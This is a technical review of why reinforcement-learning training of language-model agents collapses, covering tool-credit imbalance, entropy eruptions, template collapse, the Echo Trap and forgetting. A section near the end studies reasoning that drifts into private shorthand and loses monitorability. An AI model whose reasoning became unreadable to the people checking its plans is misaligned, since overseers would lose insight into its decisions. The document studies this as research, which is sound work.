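Averaging the loss over tokens adds to the effect because it gives longer attempts more weight. Total tool credit was negative in 80.8% of batches, but in 8.2% when the researchers recalculated it for the same batches with each attempt weighted equally. Much of the problem therefore depends on the averaging rule, although the recalculation can't show whether a different rule would have prevented the decline.

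The account also doesn't explain why the model used tools slightly more often, since negative credit for calls should make them rarer. Perhaps the updates shifted probability from the model's usual, working calls to less reliable ones, while other signals kept it choosing to use tools.

The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), has three parts:

- Advantage projection raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens by the same amount if their average is negative, so that the average becomes zero. In the example, the average is −0.18, and the correction changes the two advantages to +1.59 and −0.53. Calls in the correct attempt keep their lead over the others.
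- Decision contrast compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts at the same problem that did not. It then adjusts the advantages of the tokens that open a call or a direct answer in favour of the better choice.
- Supervised replay stores calls from correct attempts and continues to train on them in their original contexts.

TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.63% to 33.24% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 39.90% to 43.51% for a 3-billion-parameter model. WebShop success rose from 56.8% to 67.2%. Removing any one part of the method lowered the smaller model's mathematics accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points, so correcting the negative credit explains only some of the gain. Replay is the part most clearly aimed at preserving the model's ability to write working calls, since it trains the model to write them regardless of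 what the current batch contains. The experiments did not measure variation between training seeds.

### Cyclical entropy eruption

Training on failed outputs can also degrade successful ones without any imbalance in tool calls, because all outputs share the same weights. Li, Im and Li (2026) studied this effect in *Cyclical Entropy Eruption*, using models trained on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with search. Entropy usually falls early and stays low in single-turn mathematics training, but in their agents it fell, rose sharply, subsided and then often rose again.

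Agents learn to format actions correctly before they get much better at the task. The share of valid actions rises quickly in the first updates, and entropy falls as the policy stops producing many malformed variants. An agent's success rate is its chance of producing a valid format multiplied by its chance of solving the task when the format is valid. If these are 10% and 60%, the agent succeeds 6% of the time. Raising the first by 10 percentage points adds 6 points of success, while raising the second by 10 points adds only one. Reward therefore mainly reinforces valid formatting until the model has largely learned it.

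Once nearly all attempts are valid, successful and failed ones share most of their structure and vocabulary. Li, Im and Li compared hidden representations, the vectors that the network computes at each token before turning them into probabilities. Successful and failed attempts overlapped heavily, and agent attempts clustered more tightly than replies to ordinary chat requests.

**Suppressing failures can suppress successes.** Let $\ell_i$ be the log-probability of attempt $i$ and $g_i$ its gradient. The dot product $\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ measures how far an update that raises the probability of attempt $j$ also raises that of attempt $i$. With learning rate $\eta$ and group size $G$, a small update changes the log-probabilities at the rates

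$$\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j \langle g_i, g_j\rangle, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{d\ell_i}{dt} = \eta\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j c_j,$$

where $c_j = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ is the average alignment of attempt $j$ with the group. The second equation is the likelihood lemma. In words, the average log-probability of the sampled attempts falls if the negative advantages, weighted by alignment, outweigh the positive ones.

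The example has one success with an advantage of +1 and a gradient of length 1, and one failure with an advantage of −1 and a gradient of length 2. The cosine of the angle between the gradients measures their similarity. The table gives the rates of change in units of $\eta$.

| | Cosine 0.2 | Cosine 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of the two gradients | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Change for the success | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 |
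| Change for the failure | 0.4 − 4 = −3.6 | 1.6 − 4 = −2.4 |
| Average | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The average falls equally fast in both cases, so with two attempts the lemma alone isn't enough to identify the harmful case. The similarity of the gradients determines whether the success loses probability along with the failure. Li, Im and Li prove, as a corollary, that every attempt becomes less probable if all the gradients are sufficiently similar and the failures' gradients are sufficiently longer than the successes'. Gradients add up over tokens, and improbable tokens contribute more, so long, unusual failures are the most likely to cause this.

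Measurements fit the explanation. Just before an eruption on WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's failed attempts aligned more strongly with their group than its successful ones did. Afterwards, the difference largely disappeared and partly reversed. The log-probability of valid attempts also fell during training. However, these observations come from the same runs, and other changes at that point could have contributed.

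Entropy rises because valid attempts, which by this stage are the probable outputs, lose probability to less probable invalid ones. For example, if the combined probability of valid outputs falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the entropy of the choice between valid and invalid rises from 0.33 to 0.61 nats.

A flatter distribution makes poor continuations more likely. Across 1,024 attempts at each of several checkpoints, replies repeated sentences more often during eruptions. They also contained more hallucinations, which on WebShop meant choosing product attributes that were not on the page. Format errors also became more frequent during eruptions.

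Eruptions subside because more varied attempts interfere less with each other, so successful ones become more likely again. As the policy concentrates again, its attempts become more similar and the conditions for another eruption return. Some damage remains because the reward also strengthens faults in successful attempts. For example, an agent that repeats itself three times and still buys the right product is rewarded for the repetition too.

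### Separating successes from failures

Li, Im and Li's remedy, Separation-Enhanced Agent Learning (SEAL), adds a small classifier during training. From the hidden representation at each token, the classifier predicts whether the token belongs to a successful attempt. With $q_{i,t}$ for the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label at token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $N$ for the number of tokens in the whole group, the extra loss is

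$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAL}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,t}\ln q_{i,t}.$$

Its gradient also reaches the language model and encourages representations that distinguish the two groups. The finished agent runs without the classifier.

Llama3.2-1B trained on WebShop with GRPO ended with a success rate of 0%, while GRPO with SEAL reached 79.69%. But Feng and colleagues' GiGPO reached 75.00% with the same model and no SEAL, so comparing actions more finely also avoided the collapse. Only one pair of runs shows the recovery with SEAL.

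Li, Im and Li repeated the GRPO comparison three times for two larger models. With Llama3.2-3B, average WebShop success rose from 67.11% to 76.95%, a gain much larger than the spread between runs. With Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 76.95% to 77.73%, a gain within the spread. SEAL seems most useful where ordinary training is unstable.

SEAL's success is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. A classifier can separate two sets of vectors perfectly even if they point in nearly the same direction, so better classification does not guarantee less interference between gradients. SEAL smoothed the entropy curves and reduced repeated sentences, but it might have done so partly by giving the model a more detailed training signal.

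### Format penalties

A more direct way to protect the format is to reduce the reward when the agent breaks it. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) requires each reply to contain exactly one reasoning field and one action field. If a reply doesn't, the reward drops by 0.1, but a more lenient parser still looks for a command so that the episode can continue where possible. Because the penalty applies to text the model wrote itself, it can teach the model to produce the format as well as enforce it.

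The strength of a format penalty under GRPO depends on the other attempts in the group. Li, Im and Li use rewards of 10 for success, 0 for failure and −0.1 for a format error. If eight attempts all fail and one of them contains a format error, GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The small penalty produces a large negative advantage because the attempts' rewards don't otherwise differ.

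If four attempts succeed and one of the four failures contains the error, that failure's advantage is −1.01, barely below the −0.99 of the readable failures. A successful attempt with one format error still gets +0.98, so training makes its malformed reply more probable. The penalty is therefore strongest while the agent is learning the format and weakest once it often succeeds, when the penalty is needed to prevent a later collapse. A reward for valid format at every step, as in Wei and colleagues' GTR, can direct the signal to the malformed reply.

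In the experiments, a penalty was not enough to prevent collapse. The Llama model that fell to 0% on WebShop was trained with both a format penalty and a KL penalty. Wang, Cui and colleagues applied the same format penalty to all their comparison methods, and some runs still collapsed.

T²PO cuts reasoning short once further tokens barely change the model's uncertainty, and resamples turns whose uncertainty is close to that of the previous turn. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached 81.64% success on WebShop, compared with 73.83% for GiGPO. Success fell to 61.32% without a preliminary stage of supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts. The researchers report that this stage made the model's formatting more accurate, but that too much of it harmed reasoning.

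### Leaving the environment's text out of the loss

An agent's context also contains text that it did not write, such as search results. If the loss includes these tokens, training makes a retrieved passage more probable after a successful attempt and less probable after a failed one, as though the model had written it. If a long passage contributes 500 tokens and the model writes 100, 83% of the terms in the loss come from the passage.

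Loss masking excludes the retrieved passages from the loss but leaves them in the context for the model to read. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reasons that the model is not meant to generate these passages, and *R-Search* (2025) warns that training on them adds noise and pulls the update away from its objective. *Search-R1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with and without the mask, and found that masking made training steadier and produced larger gains.

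Masking helps preserve existing skills by removing updates unrelated to the agent's choices, but it does not teach or enforce a format. It also cannot correct harmful updates to the agent's own tokens. The mathematics agent in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* deteriorated even though its loss already excluded tool output.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents malformed output during generation. Software converts the required format into rules and assigns zero probability to any token the rules do not allow next. If a collapsed model would otherwise end its turn immediately after opening a tool call, the software can block the end-of-turn marker so the model must continue with a function name.

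Constrained decoding enforces the output format without changing the weights. It might recover some useful calls from a model like Hao and colleagues' Qwen2.5, which still worked in another format. But it also hides the damage, because the parser stops rejecting replies even if the model would almost never write a valid one unaided.

Requiring a valid output format can also prevent a model from taking the right action. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a production system that offered tools but required every response to follow a JSON format. The format's rules did not allow the marker that opens a tool call, so several models produced valid JSON and never called a tool. When the researchers let the models use tools first and applied the format only to the final response, the models called tools again.

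Training can help a model work within such constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt models to a required grammar. Across three structured-output tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained output by an average of 9.8 points when the model always chose its most probable permitted token. The training improves the content within the enforced format, which is a different skill from producing the format unaided.

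### Whether the explanations are compatible

The accounts of collapse mostly describe different steps in a causal chain, so several could be true of the same run. Hao and colleagues' shift in control tokens describes the damage and could have more than one cause. Negative tool credit and gradient interference both worsen when failed attempts are long. An agent that retries after an error adds tool calls with negative credit, and the longer attempt also tends to have a larger gradient, which can make similar successful attempts less likely. The unproductive turns that T²PO targets would have the same effect, and extreme probability ratios after tool output could make individual updates more damaging.

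Two of Hao and colleagues' findings are harder to reconcile with the cycle. Negative tool credit should make the marker that opens a call less common, but in their experiment it spread. Their model also ended up repeating one empty call, although an eruption makes output more varied. The cycle could account for this repetition if malformed calls first appear while entropy is high and the policy then concentrates on one of them. The polluted stage before the final collapse fits this sequence, but confirming it would require measuring entropy, tool credit and control tokens in the same run.

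Negative tool credit is also unlikely to explain every case. Eruptions occurred in both ALFWorld and WebShop, where nearly every turn should contain a command. Successes and failures in these environments should therefore differ much less in command tokens per turn than they do when tool use is optional. TACA still improved results on WebShop, perhaps because supervised replay makes valid commands more probable regardless of what had been suppressing them. Hao and colleagues' alternating demonstrations could work in the same way.

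## Reasoning that stops responding to the situation

An agent can keep to its output format perfectly and still write reasoning that has little to do with its situation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, described an early form of this problem in small Qwen2.5 models. They used four environments:

- Bandit is a single choice between two options with symbolic names. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it pays 0.25 on average.
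- Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
- Frozen Lake is a grid of slippery tiles with holes. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal.
- WebShop is the simulated shopping site.

The StarPO training framework updates the model on whole episodes with either PPO or GRPO. In Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved and then collapsed with both algorithms, though later with PPO. GRPO was more stable than PPO on Frozen Lake, perhaps because PPO has to predict future reward, which random slips make difficult. Neither algorithm collapsed on WebShop.

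### The Echo Trap

Before training, the Bandit agent speculated about what the arms' names might imply, such as that dragons suggest strength and phoenixes agility. By step 150, its replies were near-copies of one sentence, "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", and gave no reason for the choice. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap, in which a model trained on its own outputs keeps reinforcing phrases that once earned a reward until its replies contain little else.

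The Bandit example is weak evidence of harm by itself, because Dragon is the better option and repeating a fixed sentence doesn't hurt the agent's performance. But reasoning also shrank in Sokoban, where every puzzle is different, from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. The reward did little to prevent this. In one Sokoban episode, the agent plans to "push the target", which is impossible, and later misjudges where the box is, but its moves happen to solve the puzzle and earn the full reward.

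Wang and colleagues looked for signs that precede a collapse. The most useful was the standard deviation of the reward among attempts at the same task. On Frozen Lake with PPO, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. A drop is ambiguous, though, because rewards also become uniform when every attempt succeeds. In Bandit, the standard deviation reached its lowest point around step 70, but the average reward kept rising until step 120. Spikes in the size of the gradient were a more reliable sign but came too late to help. On Frozen Lake, they began at step 90, when the average reward collapsed.

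StarPO-S, the stabilised version of StarPO, makes three changes. It trains only on the tasks whose attempts differ most in reward, removes the KL penalty, and lets updates raise probabilities further than they can lower them. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it for the whole run. GRPO benefited less from this filtering. The other two changes also delayed collapse and raised peak success when tested separately.

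Even when stable, the agents did not plan well. Agents trained with StarPO-S solved 20.3% of Sokoban puzzles, whereas agents trained by supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 solutions from a search algorithm solved 74.6%.

### Varied text that ignores the situation

In template collapse, the reasoning still varies between samples but no longer depends on the situation. Measuring entropy therefore does not detect it, although a drop in entropy can reveal the Echo Trap, in which the text becomes repetitive.

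*RAGEN-2* defines template collapse with an identity from information theory. Let $X$ be everything the model has read when it starts to reason, and $Z$ the reasoning it writes. Then

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X).$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the total diversity of the reasoning across all situations, and $H(Z \mid X)$ is its average diversity within one situation. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the situation that produced it. Training software that monitors entropy usually tracks something close to $H(Z \mid X)$.

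The table compares four ways of reasoning for a hypothetical agent that has the mug in view half the time. Where a row allows more than one text, each is equally likely.

| What the agent writes | $H(Z \mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ | $H(Z)$ | Name in *RAGEN-2* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of "take the mug" when it is in view, two of "search elsewhere" when it is not | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | Diverse reasoning |
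| One wording for each situation | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Compressed reasoning |
| "I will proceed carefully" or "Let me think about the goal", in both situations | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | Template collapse |
| "I will proceed carefully" every time | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

When an agent moves from the first row to the third, its reasoning loses all connection to the mug, but the entropy within each situation stays at 0.69. An agent in the second row looks worse by that measure, although its reasoning always fits the situation.

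Real agents can be between these cases. If a fraction $\alpha$ of an agent's texts is boilerplate, drawn from the same stock in every situation, the mutual information is at most $1-\alpha$ times what it would be without the boilerplate. For example, if 30% of the texts are boilerplate, the mutual information is at least 30% lower.

Wei and colleagues had earlier described "thought collapse" in agents that receive images. In one of their ALFWorld episodes, the agent must put a keychain in a safe. On two successive turns, it says that the image shows a lamp next to a TV stand and that this is irrelevant. It then heads for the safe without having found the keychain.

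### Matching reasoning to its prompt

As with the probability of a command, an exact calculation of the mutual information is out of reach, so *RAGEN-2* replaces it with a retrieval test. Take a batch of $P$ prompts with $G$ reasoning texts for each. For every text, compute the probability that the model would have given it after each of the $P$ prompts, and check whether the true prompt gives the highest value:

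$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, i = \arg\max_{j}\, \ln \pi_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j) \right].$$

If the reasoning ignores the situation, it is equally likely under every prompt, and the accuracy of matching it to its true prompt falls to chance, which is $1/P$ for $P$ prompts. Chance is 1.56% for 64 prompts and 12.5% for eight. A continuous version takes the text's log-probability under its true prompt and subtracts the log of its average probability across all prompts. Both versions reuse the texts from training and need no second model.

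During training on Sokoban and similar tasks, retrieval accuracy declined before the success rate did, while the entropy within each situation stayed high. Checking the format would not have revealed the problem, since some runs with low mutual information produced almost perfectly valid replies.

*RAGEN-2* then compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and amounts of filtering. The rank correlation with task success was +0.39 for the best mutual-information measure and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in ranks, and some of it may come from the filtering, which tended to raise both mutual information and task success.

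In individual runs, retrieval accuracy can be only loosely connected to success rate. One Sokoban run that selected training tasks by reply length had a retrieval accuracy of 91% but a peak success rate of 16%, and then collapsed. Another, with a different filter, had an accuracy of 36% and the highest success rate in the comparison, 45%. The test measures whether the reasoning depends on the situation, not whether it is correct. An agent that recommended the wrong drawer in each kitchen would pass, as would one that merely copied a line of the prompt into its reasoning.

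### A proposed cause, premise by premise

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to an imbalance between the task gradient, which comes from the rewards, and the regularisation gradient, which comes from the KL penalty and an entropy bonus. The entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its distribution spread out.

**When rewards hardly vary, the task gradient is weak.** This follows from a bound for advantages that are not divided by their standard deviation:

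$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)} \cdot \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\|^2}.$$

If half the attempts at a task earn 10 and half earn 0, the standard deviation of the reward is 5. If eight attempts all fail and one of them also has a format penalty of 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.033. The largest possible task gradient is then about 150 times smaller than in the first case, provided the second factor is the same.

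*RAGEN-2* sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the gradients in each. The task gradient grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest. It was still substantial where rewards barely differed, even though it carried almost no useful signal there.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which turns even tiny differences in reward into large advantages, so the bound no longer shrinks. *RAGEN-2* proves that the minimum noise in the gradient estimate grows in proportion to 1/variance under this rule. The task gradient in GRPO is therefore better described as noisy than weak.

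The measurements directly support the premise that the KL and entropy terms keep their strength. The regularisation gradient was about the same size in all six groups, as expected for terms that do not depend on the reward.

The claim that these terms then erase the differences between situations is the weakest step in the argument. *RAGEN-2* calls both terms "input-agnostic", but the KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model on the same prompt. If the reference model reasons differently about a fridge and a countertop, the penalty pulls the policy towards that difference. *RAGEN-2* also proves in its appendix that a policy sufficiently close to the reference model in KL divergence must have similar mutual information.

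The entropy bonus is a more likely cause. Suppose an agent writes one text 90% of the time when the mug is in view and another text 90% of the time when it is not. The mutual information between text and situation is 0.37. If an entropy bonus flattens both distributions to 60/40, the entropy within each situation rises from 0.33 to 0.67, while the total entropy stays at 0.69. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the entropy within each situation, so it falls to 0.02.

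Experiments that varied the two terms do not establish whether they cause the collapse. A very strong entropy bonus led to instability and collapse, as the explanation predicts. But the appendix reports that mutual information stayed stable with entropy regularisation and with KL regularisation, and fell sharply in the baseline run without these interventions or filtering. If the two terms caused the collapse, strengthening them should have made it worse. A run with both coefficients set to zero would be more informative, because if reasoning still turned into templates, something else would have to be responsible.

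One possible cause is noise in the updates. Even updates in random directions move the weights away from their starting values, and the expected squared distance grows in proportion to the number of steps. Wang and colleagues had already suggested another possible cause when explaining fading reasoning. The reward does not distinguish good reasoning from a lucky sequence of moves, so it does not favour a specific analysis over a stock phrase.

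### Training on the tasks with the most varied rewards

The remedy in *RAGEN-2* builds on the filter from StarPO-S. It ranks the tasks in a batch by reward variance and keeps the fewest top-ranked tasks that together account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. If eight tasks have variances of 6, 3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0, the total is 10 and the filter keeps only the first two. The number of tasks it keeps therefore changes from batch to batch and falls late in training, as more tasks give uniform rewards.

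Filtering raised peak success in 30 of the 40 combinations of task, model and algorithm tested. Most of the exceptions were losses of less than a percentage point, but with GRPO on Frozen Lake success fell by 3 points, and by 5 in a separate comparison. Reward variance differed little between tasks there, so the filter discarded data without separating useful tasks from useless ones.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Sokoban, three comparisons with apparently the same settings report increases from 12.9% to 28.9%, from 15.6% to 23.6%, and from 17% to 38%.

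To test whether reward variance itself matters, the team trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the tasks in every batch.

| Tasks used for training | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

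Mutual information falls as reward variance falls, and success roughly halves from the upper quarter to the lower. But entropy is almost as high in the last row as in the first. These results are good evidence that tasks with uniform rewards make poor training data. The cause is unclear, because the filter removes a task's noisy reward signal and its regularisation terms together.

Two further results suggest that filtering can also help in ways other than improving reasoning. One experiment kept all tasks but used only the eight best and eight worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In the other, training only on the half of the tasks with the lowest variance still gave a peak success rate of 29%, compared with 17% for training on all tasks. Part of the benefit may come from using less data for each update.

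The method also depends on rewards that reflect what the agent did. Making Frozen Lake more random lowered mutual information, and the advantage of filtering disappeared once at least 80% of moves were random, when high reward variance is mostly due to luck.

### Diverse actions and diverse text

An agent's success can keep rising while its reasoning degrades, so it may not need to reason. Wang and colleagues tested this by training agents to answer without reasoning. In Bandit, success fell from 100% to 81%. In Sokoban, it hardly changed, and on puzzles with unfamiliar symbols the agent without reasoning did better, at 26% compared with 19%.

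*When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger effect in household tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and training | ALFWorld, with reasoning | ALFWorld, without | WebShop, with reasoning | WebShop, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, supervised | 39.7 | 19.9 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 64.6 | 61.4 | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
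| 7B, supervised | 63.8 | 46.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B, PPO | 80.4 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.1 | 72.9 |

Reasoning helped every agent that learned from demonstrations and hurt every agent trained with GRPO. With PPO, the differences were small and mixed. The result does not extend to all tasks, since removing the reasoning in Zhai and colleagues' NumberLine game cut peak success by more than two thirds.

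Zhang and Zhang's explanation is that reasoning makes the agent try fewer actions. An agent that has just written that it should check the fridge will almost certainly go to the fridge. They call this "exploration contraction" and measure it with action entropy, the average entropy over only the $k$ tokens of the command:

$$H_{\text{action}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s, a_{<j})\big),$$

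where $a_{<j}$ is the part of the command already written and $s$ includes the reasoning, if there is any. Entropy over the whole output mostly reflects the reasoning, because the command is so short. An agent can phrase its thoughts in a hundred ways and still issue the same command each time. In ALFWorld, action entropy was generally lower when the agent reasoned first.

An agent can still explore when its action entropy given the reasoning is 0. Suppose it recommends the fridge in half of its reasoning texts and the countertop in the other half, and always follows the recommendation. Its action entropy given the reasoning is 0, but across repeated attempts it visits both places equally often, with an entropy of 0.69. Lower action entropy after reasoning therefore shows that the text largely determines the command, and it means less exploration only if the agent keeps recommending the same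 thing. Counting the different commands that an agent issues from the same state would directly test whether it explores less.

The proposed remedy, ActRe, trains the agent in two stages. In the first, the agent writes the command before the reasoning, and the software samples key command tokens more randomly. In the second, the agent goes back to writing the reasoning first. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, ActRe reached 83% on ALFWorld, compared with 73% for GRPO. Sampling the entire output more randomly gave 75%, and an entropy bonus gave 78%, which fits the view that varying the wording helps less than varying the actions.

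ActRe's 83% success rate on ALFWorld is about the same as GRPO's without reasoning. The method therefore recovers the success lost by adding reasoning, while the agent still produces reasoning text. The success rate doesn't measure whether that text depends on the situation.

### Whether others can read the reasoning

Reasoning can also turn into private shorthand that is hard to read but may contain everything the model needs. This is almost the opposite of template collapse, which produces stock phrases that are easy to read but uninformative. Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026) mention in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solves the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 while planning in its own algebraic notation. Such text could pass the retrieval test and still be useless to a person checking the agent's plans.

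Most measurements so far come from mathematics and other single-turn problems. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output. They prove that supervised fine-tuning puts an upper limit on this drift but rewarding only the final answer does not, because any reasoning text that leads to the right answer gets the full reward, however strange it is. In one example, a model trained on school mathematics problems confuses the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

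The experiments suggest that drift is greatest on new kinds of task, where the model cannot just make more use of reasoning it already has. Models trained in separate runs from the same starting model also developed different language habits, so one might not be able to follow another's reasoning even though both were trained on the same tasks.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any fixed limit on drift limits the achievable reward, and conclude that readability may have to suffer as models improve. The theorem does not fully support that conclusion, because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, and it grows without limit as a model stops giving answers that people sometimes give. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model with an error rate of one in a thousand has a drift of 0.37, and one with an error rate of one in a million has a drift of 1.06,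 even if both reason exactly as people do. Sullivan and Koller reply that when the same words are followed by different answers, their meaning has changed. This is a reasonable point about problems most people get wrong, but it is less convincing when a model only makes fewer slips than people do.

The loss of readability can be modest. Jiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with GRPO, then let it alternate reasoning steps with a frozen copy from before training. The pair kept 94.3% of the trained model's solo score. With tandem training, in which the frozen copy also writes about half the words during training, the pair kept 99.8% and solo performance was about the same, so in this case making the reasoning easier for a weaker model to continue did not reduce accuracy.

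Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, compared 12 finished models by giving part of each model's reasoning to weaker models to complete. More accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning (correlation −0.39). But the models differ in size, data and training method, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

The difficulty of the training tasks seems to affect monitorability, which is how well the reasoning reveals what led to the answer. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), reinforcement learning on easy or mixed problems improved monitorability considerably more than training on hard ones, and allowing longer replies during training reduced it in most domains. This agrees with Sullivan and Koller's finding about new tasks.

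Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's reasoning more responsive to its surroundings. *$R^3$* (2026) compares a robot-control model's reasoning on the same 30 scenes at three points. The original model's reasoning was rambling, and it followed the required format in 19 scenes. After an intermediate training stage, the format was correct in all 30, but the reasoning was terse, averaging 563 characters. After reinforcement learning, the format was still correct in all 30, and the reasoning averaged 696 characters and referred more closely to the state of the scene.

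## Loss of abilities outside the training task

An agent can lose abilities that its training task does not require while still writing valid commands and relevant reasoning. The reward does not measure these abilities, so nothing in training directly counteracts their loss. In controlled comparisons, models forget far less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, but some agent developers still report serious losses.

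### How learning in one situation changes behaviour in another

Forgetting can begin within the training task, because early in training the agent reaches only some of the task's situations. For example, an agent that cannot yet find the egg it must heat never gets to use the microwave. Each update still changes the weights that determine what it would do at the microwave, and it gets no experience there to correct the change. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes this process in small networks that learned games and robot tasks. The paper calls situations near the start "close" and those beyond them "far". A pretrained skill in the far situations can disappear while the agent is still learning the close ones.

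The simplest example has two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and one adjustable number, $\theta$, that controls the agent's behaviour in both. In $s_0$, the agent moves to $s_1$ with probability $\theta$. In $s_1$, it stays with probability $2|\theta - 0.5|$. Reaching $s_1$ or staying there gives a reward of 1, waiting in $s_0$ gives 0, and falling back to $s_0$ gives −1. Each step of delay multiplies future rewards by 0.9. Pretraining took place only in $s_1$ and set $\theta$ to 0, which keeps the agent there forever. Fine-tuning then starts the agent in $s_0$.

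| $\theta$ | Chance of moving to $s_1$ | Chance of staying in $s_1$ | Expected total reward from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of fine-tuning) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.11 (end of fine-tuning) | 0.11 | 0.78 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 (best policy) | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Fine-tuning raises $\theta$ from 0 to 0.11, where a small step in either direction lowers the reward. The agent now sometimes reaches $s_1$ but is worse at staying there, which it had mastered before fine-tuning. The policy at $\theta = 1$ does both perfectly, but reaching it means passing through much worse policies. The reward rises throughout training, from 0 to 2.22, so the training curve does not show the lost skill.

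Whether a skill survives fine-tuning depends on how the network stores it. In another toy task, an agent walks right to fetch an apple and then left to bring it home. Its policy has two parameters, one that multiplies a signal for the current phase and one that pushes the agent in the same direction in both phases. Pretraining covers only the walk home. If the agent has learned to go left mainly through the constant push, learning to fetch the apple reverses that push and ruins the walk home. If it relies on the signal, the two phases interfere much less. Forgetting increased when Wołczyk and colleagues weakened the signal. A language model could similarly learn to reply in JSON as a general habit or as a response to household prompts, and only the general habit would damage its ability to hold a conversation.

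The same loss of ability occurred on a larger scale in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The starting policy had learned from 115 billion moves by a rule-based program and scored about 5,000 points, but it rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning with PPO made the policy worse, and it did not recover. Adding a penalty for departing from the starting policy raised the score above 10,000. The agent still struggled to keep its skill at a box-pushing level deeper in the dungeon. The penalty applied only in states that the agent visited, and the agent did not reach that level early in training.

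Relearning is slow. A simulated robot that already knew the last two of four steps lost them while it practised the first two, and ended up learning no faster than a robot trained from scratch. The networks in these experiments were small (33 million parameters in NetHack), and none had more than a billion parameters. But a language-model agent may have even less chance to relearn ordinary conversation, because practising household chores never leads to a situation that would teach it, whereas a game-playing agent can reach the far states of a game as it improves.

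### The argument of *RL's Razor*

This mechanism suggests that reinforcement learning should damage a language model badly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that it usually does not, for the following reasons:

- Forgetting grows with the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task.
- On-policy training, in which the model learns from its own current outputs, reaches high reward with little divergence.
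- On-policy reinforcement learning therefore causes little forgetting, even without a KL penalty.

One study trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning, under dozens of settings. The GRPO reward depended only on correctness. The study then measured lost abilities with six standard tests, covering areas such as general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Among models with the same accuracy on the new task, those trained with GRPO scored almost the same on these tests as before training, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning scored substantially lower. The difference was largest when the new task was mathematics.

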